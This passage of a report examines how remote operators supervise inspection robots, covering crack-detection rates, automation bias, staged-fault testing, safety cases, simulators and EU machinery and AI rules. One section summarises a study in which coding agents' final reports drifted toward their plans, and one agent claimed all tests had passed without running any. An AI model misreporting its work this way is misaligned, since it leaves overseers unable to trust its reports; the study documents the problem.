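- how long the robot can wait in each part of the site before it comes to harm.

The third and fourth need several robots, so the same operators would then supervise one, two, four and six of them over full shifts. Trainers would introduce silent faults and network failures without warning. The site should compare missed faults and stranded robots per hour of robot operation, since the average workload score could be acceptable even if one robot in six waits too long. On some shifts, operators should be allowed to review findings but not redirect the robots, as in Brisbane, to show whether their interventions are worth the attention they take.

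Network failures need the most test runs. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of them end without harm, a site would need 59 runs in a row without harm at the ratio of robots to operators it wants to use. It could do most of these runs in a simulator if it first checked the simulated waiting and restart times against the real robots. A change to the robots' software or the operators' screens could alter any of these times, so the site would then have to measure them again.

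## Do operators rely correctly on what the robot reports?

A robot can complete its route perfectly and still miss a crack. Operators get quick feedback on the robot's movement, because a stumble or a wrong turn shows up on the screen. A missed crack looks like sound metal, and if nobody visits the site, the mistake may stay hidden until something leaks. Months of smooth rounds can justify trust in the robot's walking and navigation, but they provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of its findings. Engineers have to test that accuracy by trying the robot, and the person who reads its data, on known defects.

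### How many cracks do people find?

Engineers use two main figures to describe an inspection method. The first is the probability of detection, which is the chance that the method finds a defect of a given size. The second is the number of false calls, which are reports of a defect where there is none. Measuring both requires specimens with known flaws and many without flaws.

*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) tested 30 working bridge inspectors at Purdue University in the United States. From a lift, the inspectors examined 147 painted steel specimens up close, hung from a frame 25 feet above the ground. The specimens contained 70 known cracks, between half an inch and about 5½ inches long. On average the inspectors found 46 cracks, or 65%. The best found 60 and the worst 22. They also made an average of 90 false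 calls each, ranging from 14 to 268, so about two in three of the cracks they reported were not there. Reports of "possible cracks" counted as calls too, because somebody would have to follow them up. Inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks.

To build a detection curve, the researchers recorded each inspector's result for each crack as a hit or a miss, which gave 2,100 results, and fitted a log-odds model. In its usual form this is

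ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × a

where p is the probability of detection, a is the crack's length or its logarithm, and b₀ and b₁ are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The curve put a 1-inch crack at 50% and a 5½-inch crack at 90%. Those two points imply about 73% for a 3-inch crack if the model uses length, and about 80% if it uses the logarithm.

Results varied widely around the curve. Three inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones. All 30 inspectors missed one 3¼-inch crack, but 23 found the shortest crack. A curve also applies only to the conditions of its test. On unpainted weathering steel, where rust gradually covered the cracks, 11 inspectors found an average of 11% of them.

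A remote operator's job is closer to reviewing video at a desk than to inspecting by hand. In *Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks* (Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), 19 inspectors reviewed drone footage. They detected cracks about as well as people who inspected the same specimens from a lift, although the hands-on inspections were more accurate. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members* (Campbell) reports large differences between inspectors with either method. Engineers who calculated the strength of a corroded bridge member also differed in how they interpreted the same kind of inspection report.

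Radiologists have similar trouble reading X-rays. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) cites research from 1959 in which they disagreed with one another on 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings on 20%. A plant owner should therefore compare a robot and whoever reads its data with the people who would otherwise do the inspection, on the same flaws, rather than with perfect detection or one inspector's good record.

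### Nine real alarms and fifty false ones

Suppose a robot photographs 1,000 inspection points, of which 10 have defects. Its detector finds 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the sound points.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points with defects | 9 | 1 |
| 990 sound points | about 50 | about 940 |

Only 9 of about 59 alarms are real, or roughly 15%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (D × p) / (D × p + S × f)

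where D is the number of defects, S the number of sound points, p the probability of detection and f the false call rate. The detector is fairly good, but there are so many sound points that 5% of them outnumber the defects. If 100 of the 1,000 points had defects, the same detector's alarms would be right 67% of the time. A trial with many defects therefore makes alarms look more reliable than they will be on site.

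An operator who opens the alarms one by one has about a 16% chance of finding that the first ten are all false. After a few such runs, dismissing alarms without checking them becomes tempting. About 85% of those dismissals are correct, which reinforces the habit. If the operator dismisses half the alarms without looking, the team finds four or five of the ten defects instead of nine with the same detector.

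The robot raised no alarm for the tenth defect, so nobody has a reason to open that point or the roughly 940 sound ones that also raised no alarm. As far as the operator can tell, the robot has caught every defect. Operators therefore see all the false alarms and none of the misses, and may learn to trust alarms too little and clean results too much. This is another reason to doubt that long practice alone calibrates trust.

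Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but usually increase misses. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial AI system on ultrasonic scans of welds with known flaws. The April 2025 version found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, and 44% of the flaws it reported were real. A version from June found every flaw but raised more false alarms. Welds in a working plant have far fewer flaws than these test pieces, so a smaller share of the alarms there would presumably be real.

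### Checking a machine's list of defects

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output without checking it properly. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied it in 70 trainees learning to examine materials without damaging them. The trainees checked results from eddy current testing, which finds flaws by how they disturb electric currents in metal. They received seven images of a weld with 36 real indications, and a list of findings that supposedly came from an automated aid. Bertović had written the list herself and planted seven errors: three missed flaws, two wrong sizes and two false alarms.

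The 68 trainees in her analysis accepted an average of 3.8 of the aid's seven errors, and each accepted at least one. All those whose screens she recorded opened every image, but only 39% measured every indication. Trainees who accepted two or three of the aid's missed flaws zoomed in and measured less often than the others. Half the trainees had read that the aid was "almost always correct" and half that it was not always correct, but the two groups' ratings of it did not differ significantly.

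About 71% of trainees also changed at least one correct size. Overall, their checking raised the detection rate from 91% to 94% but lowered the share of correct sizes from 94% to 86%. Bertović had no group that worked without the aid, so some of the accepted misses may be flaws that the trainees would have overlooked anyway. She points to a comparison by Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in which people reading mammograms with detection software found fewer of the cancers the software had missed than people reading without it.

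Newer studies mostly find that AI help raises people's average accuracy, but its mistakes still mislead them. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), 276 people looked for visual defects in video games. They found more with AI help, but their accuracy dropped when the AI described or judged an image wrongly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing legal cases caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors.

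An AI can raise people's average accuracy by helping them find more of the defects it flags, even if they find fewer of those it misses. The gain is worth having, but the average can hide that loss, which matters most for inspection because the cracks with no alarm are the most dangerous.

### A quarter of an inch in four miles

Defects can be much rarer in real inspections than in these experiments. Analysts who check the tubes in a nuclear reactor's lid review the equivalent of four miles of ultrasonic data, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). Anything that deserves a closer look takes up about a quarter of an inch, or roughly a millionth of the total. In laboratory search tasks, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The images Bertović's trainees checked had about five indications each, so her results may understate how much an analyst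 would miss in a real inspection.

Sanquist and Harrison describe two American plants where analysts missed flaws visible in the recorded data. At Shearon Harris, they overlooked a 0.26-inch indication in 2012, and a review found it the following year. Noise, cramped conditions and long hours may have contributed. At Palisades, a crack grew for 12 years until it leaked in 2018. Analysts believed that cracks could not start on the inside of the tube and relied on earlier reports that had attributed the signal to the tube's shape. They compared each scan only with the previous one, which hid the slow growth. Operators could make the same error with a robot that returns to the same points every week, as each clean report could make the next one easier to accept.

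In 2025 the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden let AI screen ultrasonic inspection data before the analysts saw it. Materials Evaluation's *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* (2025) describes this as the first use of AI to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection. In earlier field trials, the AI had flagged about 3% of the data. The Ringhals analysts at first rechecked everything, but within several days they were confident that the AI was missing nothing.

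That confidence may be justified, but a few days of agreement on data with almost no flaws in it cannot show that. If there were five real flaws to find during an outage, an AI that finds only 90% of flaws would still have a 59% chance of catching all five. The qualification test before the outage is better evidence, because the AI had to find every known flaw in test pieces and analysts then had to pass a blind test using its results. EPRI Journal reports that the engineers froze the model afterwards, so the test results still apply to the software in use.

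### Reports that software writes

An operator may read a summary of a round before opening any images, or instead of opening them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much such summaries leave out, though they studied coding agents (AI programs that write and edit software) rather than robots. They compared the agent's final report with an automatic log of its actions in 5,115 sessions and found that, on average, the report mentioned about 9% of the actions.

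Much of this omission is ordinary summarising, since a typical session had 59 actions and few readers want an account of each one. Reports were about equally sparse whether or not the developer later had to correct the work, so a sparse report is weak evidence of a problem. When an agent followed its plan, its report matched its actions. More worryingly, the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had not run any. The study could not establish how common false claims are, because its automatic check of claims agreed poorly with a human reader.

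A robot might plan to photograph 40 valves but photograph only 31 because a door is closed. If its report were based on the plan rather than the photographs, the operator might read that the valve inspection was complete and had found no defects. The operator could not then tell the nine valves the robot never saw from sound ones. It is uncertain whether robots' reports go wrong in this way, but guarding against it takes little work. The software can fill in one line for each planned point directly from the robot's log, marking it as inspected, not inspected or unusable, and leave only the summary to a language model.

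### Which remedies are worth having?

A coverage map marks on a plan of the plant which surfaces the camera recorded, from what distance and how sharply. It is probably the best protection against skipped points, but it depends on accurate data about the robot's position, and a fully covered surface can still have a crack that nobody noticed. A site could test the map by blocking a few points without warning operators and counting how often they notice the gap and order a second visit.

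Access to the raw images and scans is necessary, since an operator with only a label has nothing to check. It is not sufficient, because Bertović's trainees had every image and still accepted about half the errors. What else is on the screen seems to matter:

- *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that factory workers judged products better when the AI's verdict came with a heatmap of the image.
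- In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on an AI's verdict when they saw it together with its reasoning or confidence. When they saw only the evidence it had gathered, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong.

Neither study involved a remote inspection robot. A sensible trial would show operators the image first and the AI's judgment only after they had given their own. With a slow underwater link, operators could judge the images this way only after the vehicle had brought its data back.

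A blind second reading goes further, because the second reader never sees the first result. Sanquist and Harrison report that one inspection company routinely has two analysts read the same data this way. If two readers each found 65% of cracks and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 88%. The real gain would be smaller, because some cracks are hard for everyone to find. In Campbell and colleagues' study, all 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks.

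The case for keeping the second reader blind is reasonable but not settled. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI's answers helped people where the AI was right but brought no meaningful gain where it was wrong. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern. But in another of Bertović's experiments, checkers who believed a more experienced inspector had gone before them did better, although she had expected them to make less effort.

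Reading everything twice also takes a lot of work. In the example with 1,000 points, suppose a second reader spots 65% of defects and checks a random 100 of the unflagged points. That reader would have only about a 7% chance of finding the one defect the detector missed. Such samples are more useful for estimating the miss rate over many rounds than for catching a particular crack.

Seeded defects are known flaws that a site adds on purpose to see whether reviewers catch them. If the site added 20 images of real cracks to the example and the detector flagged 18, about 35% of alarms would show a defect instead of 15%, so reviewers who dismissed alarms would be wrong more often. Some seeded defects should carry no alarm, to test whether anyone looks beyond the flagged points. In Bertović's experiment, people who noticed an error early accepted fewer errors in total, 2.9 against 4.1. However,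 careful people would both notice errors early and accept fewer of them, so this does not prove that noticing an error early makes reviewers more careful.

Adding images of defects tests only the reviewer, or the reviewer and the detector. A cracked specimen beside the route also tests the camera, the lighting and the robot's position, but someone has to go there to mount it. The site must also remove every planted defect from the findings before anyone orders a repair. A reviewer who catches 90 of 100 planted defects has a true detection rate of roughly 83% to 94% for defects of that kind, which may be easier to see than real ones.

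To show that any of these remedies works, researchers should compare experienced inspectors who use it with others who use the AI without it, and with a group that has no AI. They should count separately how many of the defects missed by the detector each group finds. The detector in the example misses one defect per 1,000 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of these defects that inspectors catch, each group would need about 93 of them and would have to read 93,000 points. Adding defects would reduce the number of images needed, but defects would then be more common than at work, and inspectors may be more alert as a result.

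Plant owners can collect further evidence whenever a shutdown lets technicians reach the equipment. For every defect they find, someone should check what the robot's last report recorded there and whether it was already visible in the image. Technicians should also examine a random sample of points that the robot reported as sound, since otherwise they will mostly look where the robot has sent them.

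## Can the robot and its operator be tested together before deployment?

How often missions end in harm depends partly on what the operator does when the robot fails, so a company can't determine this just by testing the robot, training its operators and measuring the accuracy of its defect detector. For example, if the case for sending a robot into a radioactive cell assumes that the operator will drive it out when its navigation fails, testing the navigation checks only part of that case.

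Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warns developers in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) not to let safety depend on superhuman efforts from users, such as instant reactions in a confusing situation. Having people attempt a recovery is the surest way to find out whether it is humanly possible.

### The operator's share of the risk

In its simplest form,

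chance of harm per mission = chance of a dangerous fault × chance that the operator fails to recover from it

A dangerous fault here means one that will cause harm unless somebody intervenes. If such a fault occurs in one mission in 1,000 and operators fail to recover from one in ten of these faults, one mission in 10,000 ends in harm.

Developers can use tests and logs to estimate how often the robot has a fault. How often the operator fails to recover from a fault also depends on the person and the working day. Operators tend to watch a robot less when they trust it, they respond late when they are helping another robot, and they may be out of practice after months without a fault. These problems can get worse as the robot improves. Suppose an update halves the fault rate from one in 1,000 missions to one in 2,000, but operators now fail to recover from 25% of faults instead of 10%. Harm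 rises from 1 to 1.25 per 10,000 missions. A larger improvement that cut faults to one in 10,000 missions could not raise harm above its original rate, even if operators never recovered from a fault.

Operators can also cause harm when the robot is working properly. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, call this unsafe override: someone misunderstands what the system is doing, takes control and makes things worse. A fuller formula is

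chance of harm = f × u + (1 − f) × o

where f is the chance of a dangerous fault, u the chance that the operator fails to recover from it, and o the chance that the operator causes harm in a mission without one. If o is one in 10,000, it doubles the risk in the first example. A test with a fault in every run cannot measure it.

### How much a clean record proves

If each mission has a chance p of ending in harm, the chance of n missions in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest p that is plausible at 95% confidence after n harmless missions, which is about 3/n when p is small. So 300 harmless missions show only that the chance of harm is below about 1% per mission. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 missions, or about 47,000 if one of them ends in harm.

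The failure rate a company needs depends on how much it uses its robots. Twenty robots that each make two rounds a day complete 14,600 missions a year. About 146 of those would end in harm at a failure rate of 1%, compared with one or two at a rate of one in 10,000. That fleet would take two years to complete 30,000 missions, by which time the company is no longer testing before deployment. The test missions also have to resemble the ones that follow, because 300 summer rounds on a platform are weak evidence of how the robot and its operator will perform in a January gale.

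A clean record is even weaker evidence about the operator. If dangerous faults occur once in 1,000 missions, the chance that a 300-mission trial contains none is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The trial would probably end without a takeover, so its results would be the same however skilled or attentive the operator was. Observing the 59 takeovers needed to show a 95% recovery rate would take about 59,000 missions.

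### Staging the faults

Testers therefore have to cause faults on purpose (fault injection) so they can estimate the fault rate and the recovery failure rate separately. Suppose a robot completes 3,700 missions without a dangerous fault, and operators recover from all 72 faults that testers stage. We can then be 97.5% confident that the fault rate is below one in 1,000 missions, and 97.5% confident that the recovery failure rate is below 5%, which makes us at least 95% confident of both. Leaving aside harm from unsafe overrides, the chance of harm is then below one in 20,000 per mission. Showing this without staged faults would take about 60,000 missions with no harm.

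The value of staging faults in a trial depends on how closely they resemble real ones. Suppose nine in ten dangerous faults leave the robot visibly stuck, and operators fail to recover from 2% of those. The other one in ten shifts the robot's camera, and operators miss 60% of those. Overall, operators fail to recover from 7.8% of dangerous faults. A trial that staged only stuck robots would give a figure of 2%, and one that staged equal numbers of each fault would give 31%. Testers should report recovery separately for each kind of fault, then weight the results by how often each occurs in the field.

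A staged fault also needs to include the side effects that the real fault usually has. If a network failure strands the robot and cuts off its video, testers who strand the robot but leave the video running will overestimate how well the operator would handle the real failure.

*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) describes a simple version of fault injection in an automated laboratory. Operators used a remotely controlled arm to fix staged faults, such as a glass vial left halfway through a transfer. They already knew something was wrong, so the study did not test whether they would notice a fault.

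Recovery can also fail. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an experienced operator made 20 manual recovery attempts, and in one of them the robot collided with itself. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.1% to 25%. After the collision, the robot stopped safely and the operator could try again, which is a good reason to test what state a failed recovery leaves the robot in, as well as how often recovery fails.

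### Where to run the tests

| Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How people handle rare or dangerous faults, repeated many times | Faults missing from the model, or how people act when a real robot is at stake |
| Physical mock-up | How people cope with real hardware, camera pictures and delays | The effects of weather, radiation or months of routine |
| Supervised trial on site | Whether robot, network and working methods fit the real place | How operators cope without helpers nearby, or with faults too rare to occur |
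| Staged release | How ordinary crews perform on ordinary shifts | That the system is safe before anyone depends on it |

Most companies will need to combine several methods. Simulation is the cheapest way to repeat a fault. A mock-up can check that the simulated pictures and delays are realistic, and a site trial can reveal faults the testers didn't think to include. In a staged release, a company starts with a few robots where a failure would do little harm and adds more only if the results remain good.

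Dstl wants developers to gather evidence that the test environment closely matches the real one. Testing a robot's controller requires realistic forces and sensor noise, while testing an operator requires realistic pictures, delays, alarms and long uneventful stretches. A crude simulation connected to the real console might therefore test an operator better than a more polished one with different alarms.

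### The SeaBot simulator

One British project set out to build a simulator for this purpose. It was among 20 that received grants of up to £200,000 each, according to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. King's College London led the research with SeaBot Maritime, which trains operators, and Frontier Robotics, which makes navigation software for underwater vehicles. The team was concerned that operators who manage several AI systems may lose the skills they need in an emergency, and thought simulated challenges might help preserve them, according to King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025). The team also hoped to show that the industry could relax qualifications that now take decades to earn.

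Marine Technology News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations and Frontier Robotics Feature Human-AI Autonomous Maritime Training* (2026) describes a simulator that reproduces a small ROV's inspection of an offshore wind farm. It places corrosion, marine growth, damaged anodes and cable defects at random on the structures, so no two missions are the same. Instructors can change the current, the murkiness of the water and the sonar noise. They can also degrade the autopilot, make the camera fail or disturb the vehicle, and watch how the operator responds.

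This design is promising because it can combine two problems that researchers usually test separately. An operator studying a patch of corrosion may not notice that the autopilot is drifting, and a trial could measure how often that happens.

SeaBot's chief executive, Gordon Meadow, says the project has demonstrated for the first time that one operator can safely and effectively oversee multiple ROVs. The announcement does not give the number of operators, vehicles or staged failures, or how many failures the operators recovered from. Meadow is also one of the project's leads, and SeaBot is now turning the simulator into commercial training. The partners do not appear to have published results. ITEC's *Evolving human-AI competencies* (2026), the listing for an April 2026 conference talk, makes only general points, such as the claim that human-AI collaboration builds trust.

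The claim may be true, but supporting the word "safely" would take a lot of data. Even if 20 operators each recovered from all three staged failures, the results would at best support the claim that operators fail to recover less than about 5% of the time.

### LOTUSim-Energy

*LOTUSim-Energy* (Grosset, Dubromel and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of drones, surface vessels and underwater vehicles at an offshore wind farm. Operators can use a desktop screen or a virtual-reality headset, and can take manual control of a vehicle. The software records their actions and can track where they look. Researchers could use these records to distinguish an operator who never looked at a failing vehicle from one who looked but misunderstood what was happening.

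The simulator also models currents that change with depth, so a vehicle following a straight line drifts sideways and has to keep correcting with its thrusters. An operator being tested has to tell this ordinary drift from a failing thruster, which might be too easy if the current were constant.

Grosset and colleagues have so far demonstrated their software but report no study of operators. Their main scenario is an inspection of a turbine's foundation from the air, from the surface and under water. They have not yet tested the other tasks in their library from start to finish. They also leave realistic underwater image degradation and tests of fault detection for later. Until they add realistic image degradation, the simulator is poorly suited to testing whether an operator would notice a clouded lens.

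### A trial before production starts

The Norwegian oil company Aker BP is testing a robot on a real platform while mistakes still have relatively minor consequences. Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform* reports that the 2026 pilot is on an unmanned installation that will not export production until the third quarter of 2027. People can reach the platform only by gangway from a service vessel. Aker BP wants to know whether the robot works as intended and how people, technology and working methods work together in practice. It will monitor how the robot performs in changing weather, whether communications stay reliable, and whether the system suits staff offshore and onshore.

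Running the trial before production starts makes it safer but limits what it can show. Operators will see few of the leaks, hot bearings and process alarms that would later compete for their attention. Good results would be convincing evidence about weather and communications, but much weaker evidence about how an operator responds to a real leak. Aker BP could fill part of the gap by playing the hiss of a leak through a hidden loudspeaker and observing how the robot and operator respond.

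Aker BP will judge the pilot on reliability, availability, usability, cost, and effects on health, safety and the environment, and promises to look closely at what does not work. The published criteria do not include how often operators recover from a fault, though that might come under safety. The company may later use robots for "night operator" duties on other platforms. It would need to test recovery again for those duties, because fewer people are likely to be awake to help.

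### People who know that something will go wrong

In most experiments, faults are far too common. If an operator oversees 12 missions per shift and a dangerous fault occurs once in 1,000 missions, the operator will encounter one about every 83 shifts. A trial with one fault per shift makes faults about 83 times as common as at work, and the operator soon learns to look for them.

In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, participants watched recordings, so everyone saw exactly the same robot behavior until they intervened. This makes comparisons between participants fair, and other testers could copy the method. But the simulation stopped at each participant's first command, so nobody had to notice and correct a bad one. Participants also knew that the robot might need their help. The study therefore shows when people step in if they expect trouble, but it is much weaker evidence of whether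 they would notice trouble during an uneventful shift.

Only the first fault an operator meets in a trial is a real surprise. Testers should therefore report first faults separately, and the difference between first and later faults would give a rough estimate of how much it helps operators to expect a fault. But a test that needs 59 surprises would then need 59 operators, which is more than many sites employ.

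Sites that use the same robot and console could pool their results. They could also stage faults at long, random intervals during ordinary work. If 30 operators each faced two staged faults a year, the sites would collect 60 results a year, and the faults would still largely surprise the operators. Operators should know that such tests happen, but not when. Someone else has to watch the real robots and be able to end the test, because an operator busy with a staged emergency could miss a real one.

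### Trial staff and routine crews

The people in a trial often differ from those who will do the job. Jiang and colleagues recruited staff and doctoral students from a research agency and a university, and had difficulty finding experienced users of their simulator. Christensen and colleagues asked five experts to imagine being responsible for ten ferries, but only one real vessel required their attention, so the other nine could not distract them.

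Trial staff may do better than a routine crew because they are rested, curious and can ask the developer questions. They may also do worse, since a crew that has worked at a plant for ten years knows which noises are normal. A company can't assume that these differences cancel out, so it should draw trial operators at random from the real rota, including night staff, contractors and recent recruits.

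Using a few people many times also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose six operators each handle ten staged faults and recover from all of them. If results from the same person resemble one another moderately, with a correlation of 0.2, the 60 results are worth only about

60 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 21

independent ones. They support a failure rate below about 13%, not 5%. In the bolting study, where one person made all 20 attempts, the results cannot show how much operators differ.

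*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that remote ship operators provide evidence of their competence beyond completing a course. The skills it lists include diagnosing anomalies and taking over in an emergency. Staged faults could provide that evidence for each operator and an estimate for the whole crew.

### Putting the operator in the safety case

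Hawkins and colleagues' guidance, SACE, explains how engineers can build a safety case for an autonomous system. Engineers first define the conditions in which the system can operate safely by itself. They then argue that it is safe within those limits and remains safe if it leaves them. To support the second claim, they argue that the system recognises when it is leaving its limits, has a strategy for staying safe outside them (which may be to hand over to a person), and stays safe while control is transferred.

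SACE has no ready-made argument for that person, but engineers could write one in the same form. The main claim might read: "On this site, a qualified operator supervising up to four robots brings a robot that has left its limits to a safe state before harm occurs, in at least 95% of cases." Each supporting claim would need its own evidence:

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator learns of the problem, with or without an alarm | Staged faults of both kinds |
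| The robot avoids harm until the operator has control | Tests of its holding behaviour, and formal proofs where they apply |
| The operator can understand the problem and act in time | Timed recoveries while the other three robots also need attention |
| Everyone knows who is in control | Console tests with conflicting commands and failed handovers |
| Operators leave a healthy robot alone | Long runs without faults, with a count of harmful overrides |
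| Operators keep their skills | Repeated assessments of the people on the rota |

The time limit should run until the robot is safe because, as with the simulated ferries, taking control in time is not enough. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers take around 35 seconds to steer an automated car stably after taking over.

The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues seems too optimistic about switching to manual control after a system has left its limits. For a system still within its limits, they say the switch should be safe if the handover succeeds in time. They drop that condition for a system already outside its limits, even though the operator is then likely to have the least time and face the most confusing situation. Their separate discussion of handover covers these difficulties, so engineers should apply it to both cases.

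The guidance also deals with one autonomous system at a time, so a claim about one operator supervising four robots needs extra evidence on shared failures and waiting times.

### The work around the console

Even a detailed claim of this kind can leave out much of the operator's job. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a York research programme on the safety of autonomous systems. Many had consulted users or other interested parties, but only one, on AI for ambulance calls in Wales, had used a method for studying the whole work system that the technology would join. The other 21 included one on inspection drones and another on drones in a working mine.

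The ambulance team used interviews and observation to examine the people, their tasks, their tools, the organisation, the physical surroundings and outside influences. Testers who did the same at an inspection site might learn that the robot's operator also issues work permits, or that the only technician who can retrieve a stranded robot works only on weekdays. They would then know to stage a fault on a Sunday, or while three people are waiting for permits. The technician should also have a say, because the people who decide that a risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it, as Hawkins and colleagues point out.

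Preston and colleagues judged the projects afterwards, from their published accounts. They do not show that the other 21 missed a particular hazard, or that a wider study would have prevented an accident. They plan to develop a full human-centred framework to work alongside SACE, but in 2025 they were still gathering ideas for its requirements. So far, they mainly offer good questions to ask before designing a test.

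### Testing again after an update

SACE covers work done before deployment, so each site needs its own rule for handling later changes. Dstl advises testing again whenever the data, algorithm or hardware changes. Taken literally, this advice makes it almost impossible to demonstrate low failure rates. If a fleet completes 3,000 missions a month and receives new software every month, it completes at most 3,000 missions on each version. Even with no failures, that would only support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

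A company that needs a lower figure has to argue that some of its old evidence still applies, and the two factors in the formula help to decide which. New walking software can change how often the robot fails. It can also change how well operators recover, because they have to relearn what normal movement looks like. A new console does not change the robot's fault rate, but it can change every step of a recovery. Assigning more robots to each operator can also change every step. A new defect-recognition model may affect neither factor, but the site then needs new detection curves.

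To test the operator's part, a site could keep a library of staged faults and run them on the old and new versions with the same crews. Half the operators should start with each version, since people improve with practice. Small tests will detect only large changes. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed recoveries from 5% to 15% would require about 140 staged faults on each version, or more if a few operators handle them all. Needing this much testing for each update is a reason to prefer a few large updates a year to many small ones, although urgent security fixes cannot wait.

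After testing, the new version can go to one robot first, with an operator who is watching no others. This isn't possible when a supplier changes software for every customer on the same day, as Boston Dynamics did with its inspection service in April 2026. Plant owners who rely on an operator to catch the robot's mistakes should ask for the right to delay such changes. If they can't get it, they should assign fewer robots to each operator after each change until they have repeated the staged faults.

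## What regulators require of remote supervision

Most regulators do not require companies to stage faults and time their operators' recoveries. The current and planned rules for machinery, AI, ships and drones are all based on the assumption that someone oversees the system and can step in, but most do not require evidence that this person usually succeeds. As of December 2026, several of these rules are not yet binding.

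### The supervisor in European machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027. The 2006 directive it replaces was based on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. The new law adds a definition of "autonomous mobile machinery", which can carry out all its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's constant involvement. A walking inspection robot at a plant on land seems to fit this definition.

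The supervisor is the person responsible for watching an autonomous robot. Where relevant, the manufacturer must provide a supervisory function that lets the supervisor receive information and alerts remotely and give a few orders. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation, movement and safe positioning. The alerts must cover dangerous or unforeseen situations, present or imminent, that require intervention.

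The supervisor can order the robot to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. The supervisory function may accept these orders only while the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Taken literally, this rule would block even a remote stop after the camera fails, when a supervisor might most want to stop the robot.

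The robot must be able to protect people by itself. Its control system has to perform the safety functions even while a supervisor is giving orders. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer must also enclose the working zone, fit sensors that detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both.

The permitted orders do not include steering. An operator who steers the robot with a joystick to follow a gas leak to its source would apparently become a "driver" using remote control, which the regulation covers under separate rules.

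### When the link drops

A machine must be unable to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. If the network fails during an inspection, the supervisor can't receive information or send orders, so the function is presumably inactive and the robot has to stop. The rule for remote control is more explicit, requiring the machine to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

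Stopping is harmless in most corridors, but it could ruin a robot that is standing in high radiation. A manufacturer might argue that walking back to the dock is not "operation" but a safety function, which the robot may perform by itself. The regulation lets a supervisor order such a retreat but does not make clear whether the robot may start one after losing contact with its supervisor. Buyers should ask which reading the manufacturer has adopted, because it determines whether the robot will stay where it is or return to the dock after a network failure.

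The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent" surveillance, so the function can also be active while nobody is looking at the screen. A working network could be enough to satisfy the rule, even with nobody at the supervisor's station. Alerts reduce this problem, but only for faults that the robot can detect.

Some inspection robots fall outside the regulation. It excludes means of transport by air or on water, and machinery for nuclear installations if complying might undermine nuclear safety. It also excludes mobile offshore units and the machinery installed on them. The regulation probably covers a robot on a fixed platform, but whether it covers one that walks around a floating production vessel is debatable.

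Under the regulation, a digital change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A planned software update could therefore change which mistakes a supervisor has to look out for without meeting that definition.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Machinery Regulation's supervisory function mainly concerns movement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more relevant to the problem of wrong findings. It requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. Another article requires the company using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

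However, Article 14 will seldom apply directly to an inspection robot. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It removed most of the direct high-risk duties for AI in machinery, so manufacturers mainly have to follow the Machinery Regulation, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The European Commission must add relevant health and safety requirements for AI to that regulation.

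The most likely remaining route to high-risk status is critical infrastructure, such as gas or electricity supply, where AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component. Software that shuts down a gas line when a robot detects the sound of a leak might qualify. Software that helps staff plan maintenance probably would not, because the amended definition can exclude functions that only assist users, provided their failure poses no risk to health or safety. The status of defect-recognition software is uncertain because a missed crack can pose such a risk.

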